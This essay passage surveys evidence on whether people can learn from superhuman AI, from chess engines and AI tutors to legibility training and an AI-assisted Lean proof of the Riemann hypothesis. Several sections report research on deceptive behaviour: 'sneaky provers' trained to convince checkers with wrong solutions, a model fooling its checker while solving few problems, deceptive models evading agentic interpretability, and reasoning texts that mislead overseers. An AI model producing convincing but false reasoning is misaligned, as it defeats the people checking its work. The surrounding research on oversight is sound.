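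These figures give no evidence that people are catching up. Subtracting Carlsen's rating from either number would be misleading, though, because these engines play only one another and their rating scale has drifted away from the human one. A drop in a player's rating also doesn't prove that they are playing worse, since ratings fall when rivals improve.

In Go, no person has had a rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. People got closer to the fixed standard that KataGo provided, but the programs kept improving. In 2017 one version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top player, 3–0. A few months later AlphaGo Zero beat that version 89–11, as *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts. By the Elo formula, that result corresponds to a rating difference of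 about 360 points.

The gap in understanding is probably smaller than the gap in ratings, however. Ratings measure whether a player can find a good move with the clock running. Once an engine has shown the continuation, seeing why a move works is often much easier than finding it.

### Human and engine on the same team

For some years, a person and an engine together played better than either alone. In June 2005, the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament that allowed any mixture of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it using three computers, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Their US ratings were 1,685 and 1,398, yet they beat teams that included grandmasters. The chess supercomputer Hydra entered in two versions, and neither got through the main tournament. Only the version with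 some human help came close, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*.

Engines were then about as strong as the best people. Bilalić and colleagues report that in 2006 an engine first reached a rating of 2,872, which Carlsen later matched. University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 with a similar number by engines alone, using a later engine as the judge. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often they chose the judge's preferred move, but their errors were slightly larger on average, so the human advantage was already modest.

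The human contribution lasted longest in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards (2023) describes beating the Russian champion in a 2017 event with a move that people and machines had overlooked because it seems at first to lose a piece. Edwards had the idea, and a computer confirmed it. He later won the world championship, whose final began in 2020, but with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. By 2023, strong events regularly ended without a single win.

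The human contribution therefore seems to have nearly disappeared at the top level between 2017 and 2023. The evidence is indirect, because good play by both sides probably leads to a draw, which would hide a small human advantage. A direct test would pit human-engine teams against engines alone on the same hardware, but no rating list covers such matches.

### A limited period of partnership

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit expects many fields to follow the same course. *Cyborg Periods*, which he wrote with Rose Hadshar, describes three periods. At first people outperform machines, then teams of people and machines outperform either alone, and finally people add nothing or do harm. In a comment, Kulveit suggests asking how best to spend $1,000 on a task. In the middle period, some of the money should go to people and some to machines, but in the last, every dollar moved from machines to people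 makes the result worse.

One commenter objects that a team can't be weaker than its engine, since the person can always play the engine's move. Kulveit replies that someone whose advice is worse than the engine's 99.9% of the time has to recognise the rare case when it is better. Otherwise, they lose more than they gain by overruling the engine.

In chess, human-machine combinations stayed useful from at least 2005 to 2017. That is slightly longer than the ten-year maximum the writer Gwern gave for any such combination in a 2018 comment, quoted in *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018). In Go, programs went from far below the best professionals to far above them within about two years, leaving little time for a partnership.

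Experiments outside games fit part of this pattern. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Teams outperformed both when the people were stronger than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

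The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find and analyse 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone, which would put the average person with AI ahead of about 70% of those without it. In the 171 results where the AI was also tested alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the person alone and the AI alone. Teams that divided the work between person and AI did better, though this finding was exploratory.

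These are averages over very different tasks, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. Most experiments also tested people while they had the AI's help, so a higher score doesn't show that anyone understood more. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that most gave people little chance to learn. Teams did somewhat better when people found out whether their decisions had been right, as chess players always do.

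### From games to science

Games are in some ways the easiest place to learn from a machine. The rules never change, every game has a clear result, and a player can ask an engine thousands of questions in an evening. Scientists may wait years to find out whether an idea was right. If top players' gains level off even under these conditions, scientists might do worse.

But much of a chess engine's strength comes from search, which people can't copy. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. A player can use a concept to decide which moves to consider, but still has to calculate whether they work in the current position, without notes or a computer.

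In science, a new concept can sometimes make a long calculation unnecessary. With the idea of an inductive set, Boolos's impossibly long proof shrinks to a page or two, and anyone who learns the idea can use it on paper for as long as they like. Scientists can also name a concept and build others on it. AlphaZero's concepts seem to be more like unusual combinations of known ideas, each tied to particular arrangements of pieces.

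The record in games therefore applies to science to a degree that depends on the source of the machine's advantage. If a machine finds a result by working through millions of cases, people may learn as little from it as from Deep Blue's calculations, but if it invents a good definition, they could learn much more than any chess player has. Chess and Go show that experts can learn from a superhuman machine, but they don't establish a limit on learning in subjects where people can keep adding concepts.

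### Measuring whether a concept has passed to people

A decisive study would start by fixing the weaknesses of the grandmaster experiment. Researchers would randomly assign strong players to one of three groups, which would study puzzles built around one AlphaZero concept, random positions from AlphaZero's games, or equally surprising puzzles based on ideas people already know. If each player attempted 12 test puzzles before studying and 12 after, researchers would need at least 60 players per group to detect a difference of ten percentage points between two groups, so the study could not rely on world champions.

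The final test would include positions where the concept seems to apply but fails. Players who had only learned to expect strange moves would get these wrong. The players would also explain the concept in their own words to other players who had never seen AlphaZero's solutions, and those players would then take the same test. A second test six months later, with no engine available, would measure how much of the learning had lasted.

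To test whether such learning compounds, the researchers would teach several concepts in sequence, some building on earlier ones, and record how long each took to learn. They would then repeat the study in mathematics with machine-invented definitions, scoring people on new problems that the definitions help to solve. If people who had mastered the earlier definitions learned each later one faster than the last, with difficulty held equal, that would be the feedback Engelbart hoped for.

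## Whether AI-made explanations extend what people can grasp

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves had to work out the ideas behind them on their own, because AlphaZero can't put anything into words. But a language model can, in seconds, write a lesson, draw a diagram or invent a notation for one reader and one problem, which might take a skilled teacher hours. An AI tutor could also keep track of what the reader already knows and skip it. Software could try thousands of representations that no person would bother with, and keep the one that makes a problem easy, as the idea of an inductive set did for Boolos's proof.

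*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) describes what users want from such explanations. When an AI system recommends a different dose of a medicine, current tools might report how much each factor influenced the recommendation, such as +0.12 for age and +0.15 for kidney function. But a nurse needs to know why the change makes clinical sense for this patient. The researchers drew ten design principles from work with six nursing staff and six AI experts. The principles are evidence of what people ask for, which may differ from what helps them learn.

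### Models that teach people about themselves

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that language models should teach people how the models work. Researchers usually study a model by examining its internal parts. In agentic interpretability, the model instead holds a long conversation with the user, works out what the user knows and misunderstands, and offers help without waiting for the user to ask the right question.

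One imagined example is a chess tutor with AlphaZero's knowledge and a language model's ability to talk. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, then set puzzles just beyond what the player can do alone. The player could ask it questions, which no grandmaster could do with AlphaZero. In another example, researchers switch off parts of a model while asking it to explain what has changed. A model that gave false explanations would have to keep them consistent with what the researchers could see inside it.

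Kim and her co-authors accept that the method depends on a cooperative model and may miss important behaviour in a deceptive one, so they recommend direct inspection for high-stakes safety work. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that results are hard to reproduce because each explanation depends on the course of the conversation, and that a fluent explanation may not match the computation that produced the answer. *KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches in an early prototype, a chat assistant that runs existing inspection tools on a model and explains the results with interactive diagrams.

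### New words for machine concepts

A tutor also needs words for what it teaches. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people and machines have different concepts, so familiar words such as "good" mislead people about what a model has learned. It proposes new words that are specific enough to be informative and general enough to be worth reusing.

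Their training method relies on the way language models represent words. A model converts each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before doing anything else. The researchers add a new word, w, to the vocabulary and use it in ordinary requests. For each request, x, they supply a response that fits the concept, y⁺, and one that doesn't, y⁻. They then look for the embedding E that minimises the average of a penalty:

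L(x, y⁺, y⁻)

The penalty falls as the model comes to favour y⁺ over y⁻. Training changes only E, so the model behaves exactly as before unless someone uses the word.

The researchers tried this on Gemma, a small Google model. When they repeatedly asked it to guess a number from 1 to 9, it answered 5 or 7 so often that after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of having hit a randomly chosen target. Random guessing would give a 69% chance after ten guesses. A new word for variety greatly improved Gemma's chances.

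That word carries a human concept to a machine, but human understanding depends on machine concepts reaching people. To convey one, the researchers trained a word on the responses that Gemma had scored highest and lowest. Gemma's average score for its responses was 3.8 out of 5 when they asked for "extremely" good ones in this new sense, and 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was the opposite of good in this sense, Gemma refused to give one, from which people can learn that it tends to score refusals low.

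A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), tested new words for seven concepts, including flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers. On average, the words moved the model 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to that of the training examples. The researchers also asked the model questions about each word, had a second model summarise the answers, and used the summary in place of the word. The summaries moved the model 83% of the way, so they captured most of the words' effect.

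Some of the model's descriptions made no sense to people. When the researchers asked for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, one suggestion was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. That is 65% of the way to the training examples' average of 1.2 sentences. The word also worked on a larger Google model. A word can therefore control a machine reliably even if people learn nothing from it.

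Both papers measure how the words affect models, but not whether a person who learns such a word can better predict a model's behavior or solve a problem they couldn't solve before. Even an accurate dictionary of 10,000 machine concepts could be too long to learn.

### Testing AI-written lessons on people

Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, did test people. They tried to teach a strategy for finding the one faulty connection in an electrical circuit, which is to choose the test that splits the suspects most evenly. If p is the share of suspects in one of the two groups, the expected information from a test, in bits, is:

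H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

With eight suspects, a test that splits them four and four gives 1 bit of information, while a test that separates one from the other seven gives only about 0.54 bits.

A program learned the strategy as a set of logical rules, and language models from early 2025 turned the rules into plain-English lessons. Three language models, two of which had also written lessons, scored the results. The researchers chose from the top quarter, but first had to check for mistakes because some high-scoring lessons ignored how the circuit was wired.

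The researchers analysed results from 144 people. Forty practised with feedback but no explanation, 62 also read the AI-written lessons, and 42 read short lessons by experts. Everyone then chose tests for new circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list, all of which reward the same strategy. The three groups did not differ significantly on any task.

Among the 56 people who did best on their first attempt, the experts' lessons improved performance on circuits by about one standard deviation, while the AI-written lessons made no difference. This comparison was exploratory, so it is weak evidence. The researchers think the experts' lessons worked better because they stated the central rule briefly, while the AI-written lessons were longer than the task required.

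The lessons were fixed texts, so the study provides little evidence about tutors that adapt to each reader, and newer models may write better lessons. The way the researchers selected the lessons is a more lasting problem. The language models used as judges also rated this system's explanations above handmade ones that had successfully taught people in earlier experiments. Using one AI to generate thousands of explanations and another to pick the best may therefore produce explanations that AI judges rate highly, whether or not they teach people.

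### What readers make of a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text looks like a ready-made explanation. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which steps in it caused which. They deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of two models and recorded whether a later sentence changed. Then 80 people with university degrees answered 50 questions about which of four earlier sentences had influenced a later one. The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when at least half of them chose the same answer, it was wrong more often than not.

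In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model planned its next move instead of stating the length of a sprint. A reader might choose the earlier sentence that mentions 60 metres, but deleting that one changed nothing, presumably because the number is still in the original problem.

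The participants could presumably follow the arithmetic, which was at primary-school level, but they misjudged how the model produced its text. This mistake matters little to someone who wants to know how far James runs, but a lot to an overseer trying to predict what the model will do with the next problem.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, worry that displayed reasoning also affects how much people trust a system. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make the system look as if it thinks, and people can then treat it as an authority and let it decide for them. They argue that displayed reasoning makes such deference possible, not that it always increases deference, and they offer no experiment. They conclude that designers and teachers should discourage people from asking models for their reasons. This goes too far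 when a reader can check the reasons, because a correct calculation supports an answer even if the model reached that answer in some other way.

### Training models to write checkable solutions

OpenAI researchers tried to train models to give reasons of this kind. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues first rewarded a model only for correct answers to primary-school maths problems. The model became more accurate, but people given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and made more mistakes.

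The researchers then added a much smaller model as a checker. The large model alternated between acting as a helpful prover, rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the checker, and a sneaky prover, rewarded for wrong solutions that convinced it. The checker trained on both kinds of solution over several rounds. By the end, the large model solved far more problems than at the start, and people could judge its helpful solutions just as well as before. But Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that it solved only about 60%, against 80% for the model trained on correctness alone.

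Kim and Lee largely avoided this loss of accuracy by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution so that a weaker model can check it. In their experiment with small, older models, the solver got 57.0% of answers right, and 56.9% of the rewritten solutions were right. A single model trained to do both got 22.3% right. They did not test the rewritten solutions on people.

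Without such training, more accurate models tend to write less helpful reasoning. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave parts of 84,396 reasoning texts from 12 models to much weaker models and measured how often the weaker models could finish the problem. The correlation between a model's accuracy and the usefulness of its reasoning to weaker models was −0.39, and the most accurate model ranked eleventh out of 12 for usefulness. But a model can be both accurate and useful to weaker ones, since Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the next most accurate, ranked first for usefulness.

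The size of the gap between prover and checker may matter more. In the OpenAI experiments, training worked when the checker had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it had a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to follow. The researchers suspected that a checker can be too weak for the training to work, though they could not rule out poor settings as the cause. People's abilities stay roughly fixed as machines improve, so people may eventually be too weak as checkers.

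### Learning with an AI at hand

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Half had an AI assistant that could write the entire solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it 67%, according to Anthropic, where the researchers did the work. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill people most need to supervise AI-written code. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time.

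Results varied greatly with how people used it:

| Use of the AI assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
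| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the programmers who had no AI. They chose how to use the assistant, so they may have been better learners to begin with. Even so, asking for explanations seems to have avoided the harm but added little benefit.

Purpose-built tutors have done better. In a 2025 study at Harvard, Gregory Kestin and colleagues had 194 physics students learn one topic from an AI tutor and another in a well-run class. The students gained more than twice as much from the tutor, in less time. Teachers had designed the lessons and supplied worked solutions, so the AI delivered explanations people already had. The students also took the test straight after the lesson.

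Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) compared two AI chatbots in a study of nearly 1,000 secondary-school students in Turkey. An ordinary chatbot raised students' scores on practice problems by 48%, and a version that gave hints instead of answers raised them by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had practiced without AI. Students who had used the hint version did about as well as those who had practiced without AI, despite their much better practice scores.

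### Feeling that one understands

High practice scores can make students think they have learned more than they have, and so can clear explanations. If developers reward an AI system for explanations that users rate as clear, they are rewarding the feeling of understanding. Actual understanding can produce that feeling, but smooth prose, a simple story and the omission of hard cases may produce it more easily.

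Kirchner and colleagues saw something similar when they rewarded a model for convincing the checker, whether or not its answer was correct. Before the checker had been through several rounds of training, the model could learn to convince it while getting fewer than a fifth of the problems right. Larger checkers were harder to fool. The checker was a program, but people who judge explanations by how convincing they sound can be misled in the same way.

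Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes a 2021 experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer, whether or not it was correct. Suppose that people accept 70% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones without explanations, and 90% and 60% with them. The explanations would improve people's decisions if the system were usually right, but people would be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the difference between the two rates would still be 30 percentage points.

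Zana Buçinca and colleagues ran an experiment with about 200 people that tested ways to slow them down, such as making them wait before they could respond. This reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did, but participants disliked it. People can sometimes tell when they have learned less, as in Shen and Tamkin's study, where programmers who used AI correctly reported learning less than the others did.

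Researchers can separate understanding from the feeling of it by asking learners to predict their own scores and then testing them with the AI switched off. For the lesson on faulty circuits, the tests could be:

1. **Predicting new cases.** Learners choose the best test for an unfamiliar circuit where the obvious choice, a point halfway along the wire, splits the suspects unevenly.
2. **Finding planted errors.** Learners read correct solutions mixed with subtly wrong ones, which a sneaky prover could supply. Their score is the share of wrong solutions they reject minus the share of correct ones they reject, so rejecting everything earns nothing.
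3. **Transferring the idea after a delay.** A month later, learners search for a fault in something quite different, such as a supply chain, and nobody tells them that the old strategy applies.

If an explanation raises the scores learners predict for themselves but not their actual scores, it has produced only a feeling of understanding. Ai and colleagues tested learners on new cases and transfer, and Shen and Tamkin tested them on finding errors, but both ran the tests in the same session as the learning. A comparison group should spend the same amount of time with the best human-written explanation, since almost any lesson is better than no lesson.

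### More representations for the same reader

AI has greatly increased the number of candidate explanations, but finding the good ones also depends on testing. Trying 1,000 versions of a lesson on 40 learners each would take 40,000 people, so researchers need a substitute for most of those people. In experiments, strong models' opinions of a lesson failed to predict what people learned. Measuring whether a weak model could check a solution worked better, since solutions that were easier for OpenAI's small checkers were also easier for people. Testing simulated learners may therefore be a better way to filter lessons than asking models to critique them, though researchers would still have to test the remaining versions on people.

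There is less evidence that AI changes the reader's capacity. A tutor that knows what a student already understands can save a lot of time by skipping it. If a student knows 60% of a 100-page text, a perfect tutor would assign only the other 40 pages, which the student could finish 2.5 times faster than the whole text. The tutor can't skip any of those 40 pages, so the gain is only a constant factor.

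A better representation can do more, because it can shorten the 40 pages themselves. If software regrouped the variables in one of Halford's five-way interactions so that people had to relate only three at a time, they could understand a pattern they couldn't before, with no change in working memory. Such a discovery would help every later reader, and it might help people find the next one. But nobody has yet shown that AI can regularly find representations that people can learn and that make hard problems easier.

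## Whether a machine-made proof can be brought down to human size

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The release began the largest test so far of whether AI can put machine reasoning into a form that people can learn. The hypothesis says that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the zeta function equals zero only on one particular line. This implies that the number of primes up to any size stays close to the number mathematicians expect.

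For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard estimate gives 78,628, which is 130 too many. If the hypothesis is true, such errors are at most about the square root of the upper limit, here 1,000, multiplied by a factor that grows very slowly.

*The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026), an interactive guide that Claude made at the biologist Casey Dunn's request, explains the connection to primes with a formula of Leonhard Euler's:

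ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2<sup>s</sup> + 1/3<sup>s</sup> + 1/4<sup>s</sup> + … = 1/(1 − 2<sup>−s</sup>) × 1/(1 − 3<sup>−s</sup>) × 1/(1 − 5<sup>−s</sup>) × …

The sum uses every whole number and the product uses only primes, so mathematicians can learn about primes by studying ζ. The formula holds when s is greater than 1. Mathematicians extend ζ to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The line in the hypothesis consists of the numbers whose real part is 1/2.

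### From 17 million lines to 45 pages

Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a proof assistant, along with a four-page announcement, but no paper explaining the argument. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, counts 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, or modules. Two modules state the theorems and prove them by citing results from the rest. The longest chain of modules, each relying on the one before, has 203 modules.

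The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. Experts had already vetted mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it, so the communities did not have to work out whether he had stated it correctly. The checking programs were a bigger worry. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had found a spate of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers earlier in the year, which led him to write a checker with its own proof of correctness. It accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on Sutherland's computer.

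People then began trying to make the proof readable, mostly with AI. The table draws on Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, and on McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*.

| Date in November | Version | Made by | What the AI did | What readers take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 million lines of Lean | Alpöge | Claude worked out much of the argument and helped to formalise it | Almost everything, since nobody has read it through |
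| 22 | 265 pages | Michael Rubinstein, University of Waterloo | Claude, Codex and Gemini wrote it at his direction | Thirteen hypotheses behind the main inequality |
| 25 | 300,000 lines of Lean, and a compact edition of 76,000 | Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic | Claude rewrote the proof with them | Any step they have not worked through, though Lean has checked it |
| By 30 | 73 pages | Jimmie Adriazola, Arizona State University | Claude drafted it under his direction | The steps that Adriazola lists as unproved there |
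| By 30 | 45-page outline of the shortened proof | Michael Rubinstein | AI did much of the drafting and cross-checking | The details that an outline leaves out |

Rubinstein's 265 pages cover only the zeta function, while the Lean proof also covers a large family of related functions. Rubinstein derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, and from two estimates, which Rubinstein proves using published theorems. Rubinstein then reduces the main inequality to thirteen further statements in ordinary mathematical language, but proves none of them outright. A reader can therefore follow the end of the argument but has to rely on Lean for the hardest part.

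Others have mapped the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Bartosz Naskręcki, 2026) divides it into 14 components and links each one to the Lean code. AI helped build these guides too, and some of its labels are guesses. The map of all 175,187 modules uses a classifier to assign each module to a field of mathematics, but its labels match a language model's reading of the module only about half the time. A map can show a mathematician where to start reading, but someone still has to read the code to find out why it works.

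### How much of the shrinking was real

The proof shrank from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in five days, making it about 229 times shorter. This is weaker evidence that people can compress machine reasoning than it looks, because the original was probably far longer than it needed to be. Alpöge predicted in his announcement that the argument would soon become much simpler. He also wrote that a version in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he said three days later that this figure was a joke. He said the true length was 60,000 pages, and that he had deliberately made the text long because he could not produce anything readable anyway. He added, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end".

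Even at its true length, the proof included a lot that no mathematician needs. According to Alpöge, the first theorem in Claude's written version began with the observation that a number other than 1/2 is either greater or less than 1/2. Deleting such lines saves reading time but doesn't compress any reasoning.

At 200 lines an hour, a careful reader would need about 43 working years to read the original, nine months for the 300,000-line edition and nine and a half weeks for the 76,000-line one. But Sernau and his colleagues call the 300,000-line edition the readable one. Once a proof has no unnecessary steps left, cutting more lines can make it harder to understand, because the reader has to work out the missing steps.

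Page counts are no better a measure. The 73-page account is short partly because it leaves steps unproved. A fair comparison would compare the readable edition with a complete prose account, including whatever a trained number theorist would have to learn from other publications to follow it. Nobody had written such an account by the end of November.

### What readers can follow so far

Naskręcki's atlas summarises the proof in three steps:

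1. **An upper bound.** The proof builds sums that measure how far the primes exceed expectation. It shows that certain combinations of these sums stay below x<sup>1/2 + 9ε</sup>, where ε is as small as one likes. The bound holds for every x between some number Y and Y<sup>3/2</sup>, and Y can be as large as one likes. If Y is 10,000, for example, the range runs up to a million.
2. **No zeros to the right of the line.** A zero whose real part was greater than 1/2 would leave a trace in these sums that the upper bound rules out.
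3. **Reflection.** Apart from the known exceptions, every zero s has a partner at 1 − s. A zero with real part 0.3 would need a partner with real part 0.7, which the second step excludes. So every remaining zero lies on the line.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step, which uses several branches of number theory that take years to learn. The second step uses methods number theorists know well, and the third takes a few lines. A computer has separately checked that the hypothesis follows from the upper bound.

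Even that step contains an idea that people can state briefly. Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Stepanov's method proves a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. It limits how many points a curve can have by finding a polynomial that is zero at each of them several times over. The polynomial (x − 3)<sup>2</sup>, for instance, is zero twice at 3, because its slope is zero there too. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero m times at each of N points, then:

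N ≤ D / m

With a degree of 60 and five repeats at each point, there can be at most 12 points. More repeats give a tighter limit.

Whole numbers have no slope, so it was unclear what could replace the repeats. The new proof uses a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift imitates a repeat. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, or about 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge thought this one line would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

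The neuroscientist Tony Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search that Deep Blue used against Kasparov, but the chain of lifts suggests that Claude did more than search by brute force. Zador also used Claude to compare five Lean proofs, three found by people and two with AI. He found that the Riemann proof drew on the most fields of mathematics, an effective total of 12 out of 35, and had the largest share of links that join steps in different fields, at 29%. These figures are rough, because he sorted steps into fields mainly by the names of files and results.

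Zador adds that the proof seems, so far, to rely entirely on kinds of mathematics that already existed. This should make it easier to explain, since experts already understand each piece of mathematics it uses. But probably very few people know all the fields involved. Alpöge admitted having little mastery of some of the theory the proof relies on. Much of the difficulty in understanding the proof may therefore be the burden of knowledge, which shortening the code does not reduce.

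### Tao's five stages

Three months before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao warned in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain. His essay divides solving a problem into five stages, and he expects AI to help much more with the early ones.

| Stage | What AI can speed up | The Riemann proof at the end of November 2026 |
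|---|---|---|
| Generating a proof | A great deal | Complete |
| Verifying it | A great deal | Complete within a day |
| Explaining it clearly | Some, with a mixed record so far but large improvements likely | Partial drafts |
| Publication and acceptance by other mathematicians | The filtering of weak submissions, but not the work of human referees | Waiting for a full paper |
| Absorption into the standard theory | Least of all | Not yet begun |

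In the last stage, mathematicians restate a result in its natural generality, connect it to related results and give it "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao considers this the slowest and most valuable stage. AI systems depend on it too, because they learn mathematics from the textbooks and theories it produces.

When machines speed up only the first stages of mathematical work, a backlog forms before the later ones. Tao expects AI to produce proofs faster than people can explain them, and explained proofs faster than volunteers can referee them. The rewards for mathematicians may make the backlog worse. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed in September that mathematicians had begun to use Lean as a time-stamp, which lets them claim a theorem before writing it up in a way others can follow. Tao would give less credit for proving a theorem first and more for digestion,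 meaning explaining, refereeing and absorbing it.

He also warns that an explanation can read too smoothly. A human author who struggled with a step usually leaves signs of it, such as an apology, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation, which show readers where to slow down. AI writing can remove these signs along with the typos, so the routine steps and the hard ones look equally easy. As a young man, Tao scrawled frustrated notes on a paper by the mathematician Jean Bourgain, but he learned how Bourgain thought by working through such texts, and later sought them out.

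Rubinstein's thirteen numbered hypotheses and Adriazola's list of unproved steps restore some of those signs by showing readers where the difficulty is. Researchers could test any AI-written exposition by asking readers to name the hardest step and explain what would go wrong without it. If most chose a routine step, the text would be too smooth to show where the difficulty is.

Tao's rule is that mathematicians should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He regards a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. By this standard, the Riemann proof is correct but incomplete.

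### Whether a proof has to give insight

McBurnett recounts that a few days after the release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, said, "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true." He did not say that people would never know.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede object to calling such a result a proof at all. They argue that proofs are special because they let people believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since anyone with the right training can, in principle, check the proof. Mathematicians must therefore be able to understand and share the proof, and it should also give them insight into why the theorem is true. De Toffoli and Duede accept that ordinary proofs often have gaps and small mistakes.

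Their point about trust is weaker than it looks. Anyone with a large enough computer can download the Lean proof and check it in a few minutes, so they don't have to trust Alpöge, only the checking program and the computer. A mathematician who reads a long proof on paper also trusts other people for the theorems it cites, and their own memory for what they read last month.

The point about insight is harder to answer. *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (Enayat, 2026) describes Yehuda Rav's thought experiment, in which mathematicians can type any problem into a machine that answers yes or no. Rav thinks they would lose a great deal if they stopped writing proofs, because proofs also contain methods, distinctions and links to other problems. A Lean proof contains many of these too, but nobody benefits from them until someone extracts them.

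Whether to call something nobody understands a "proof" is partly a matter of definition, but the Riemann hypothesis is true either way. Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results on the assumption that the hypothesis is true. Those results now hold without that assumption, whether or not anyone can explain why.

McBurnett takes the opposite view to De Toffoli and Duede. He regards the work that began within days of the announcement as digestion, and is encouraged that AI is proving good at this as well as at discovery. He cites an essay in which Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT imagine AI agents that distil a huge library of machine-made mathematics into a form that suits people, with mathematicians as its interpreters. Etingof consults part-time for Anthropic, though he says his views predate that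 job. Alpöge treats difficulty in mathematics as a sign that people still lack the right concepts. On this view, people can use the present proof to look for those concepts.

Within ten days, the company Axiom extended the method to a version of the hypothesis for whole families of number systems, which gives this view some support. The extension depends on three published theorems that nobody has yet formalised for it. It shows that the method can be reused. Reuse is usually a sign that someone understands an idea, but AI did much of the work on these follow-up projects, so the extension doesn't show that any person understands the method.

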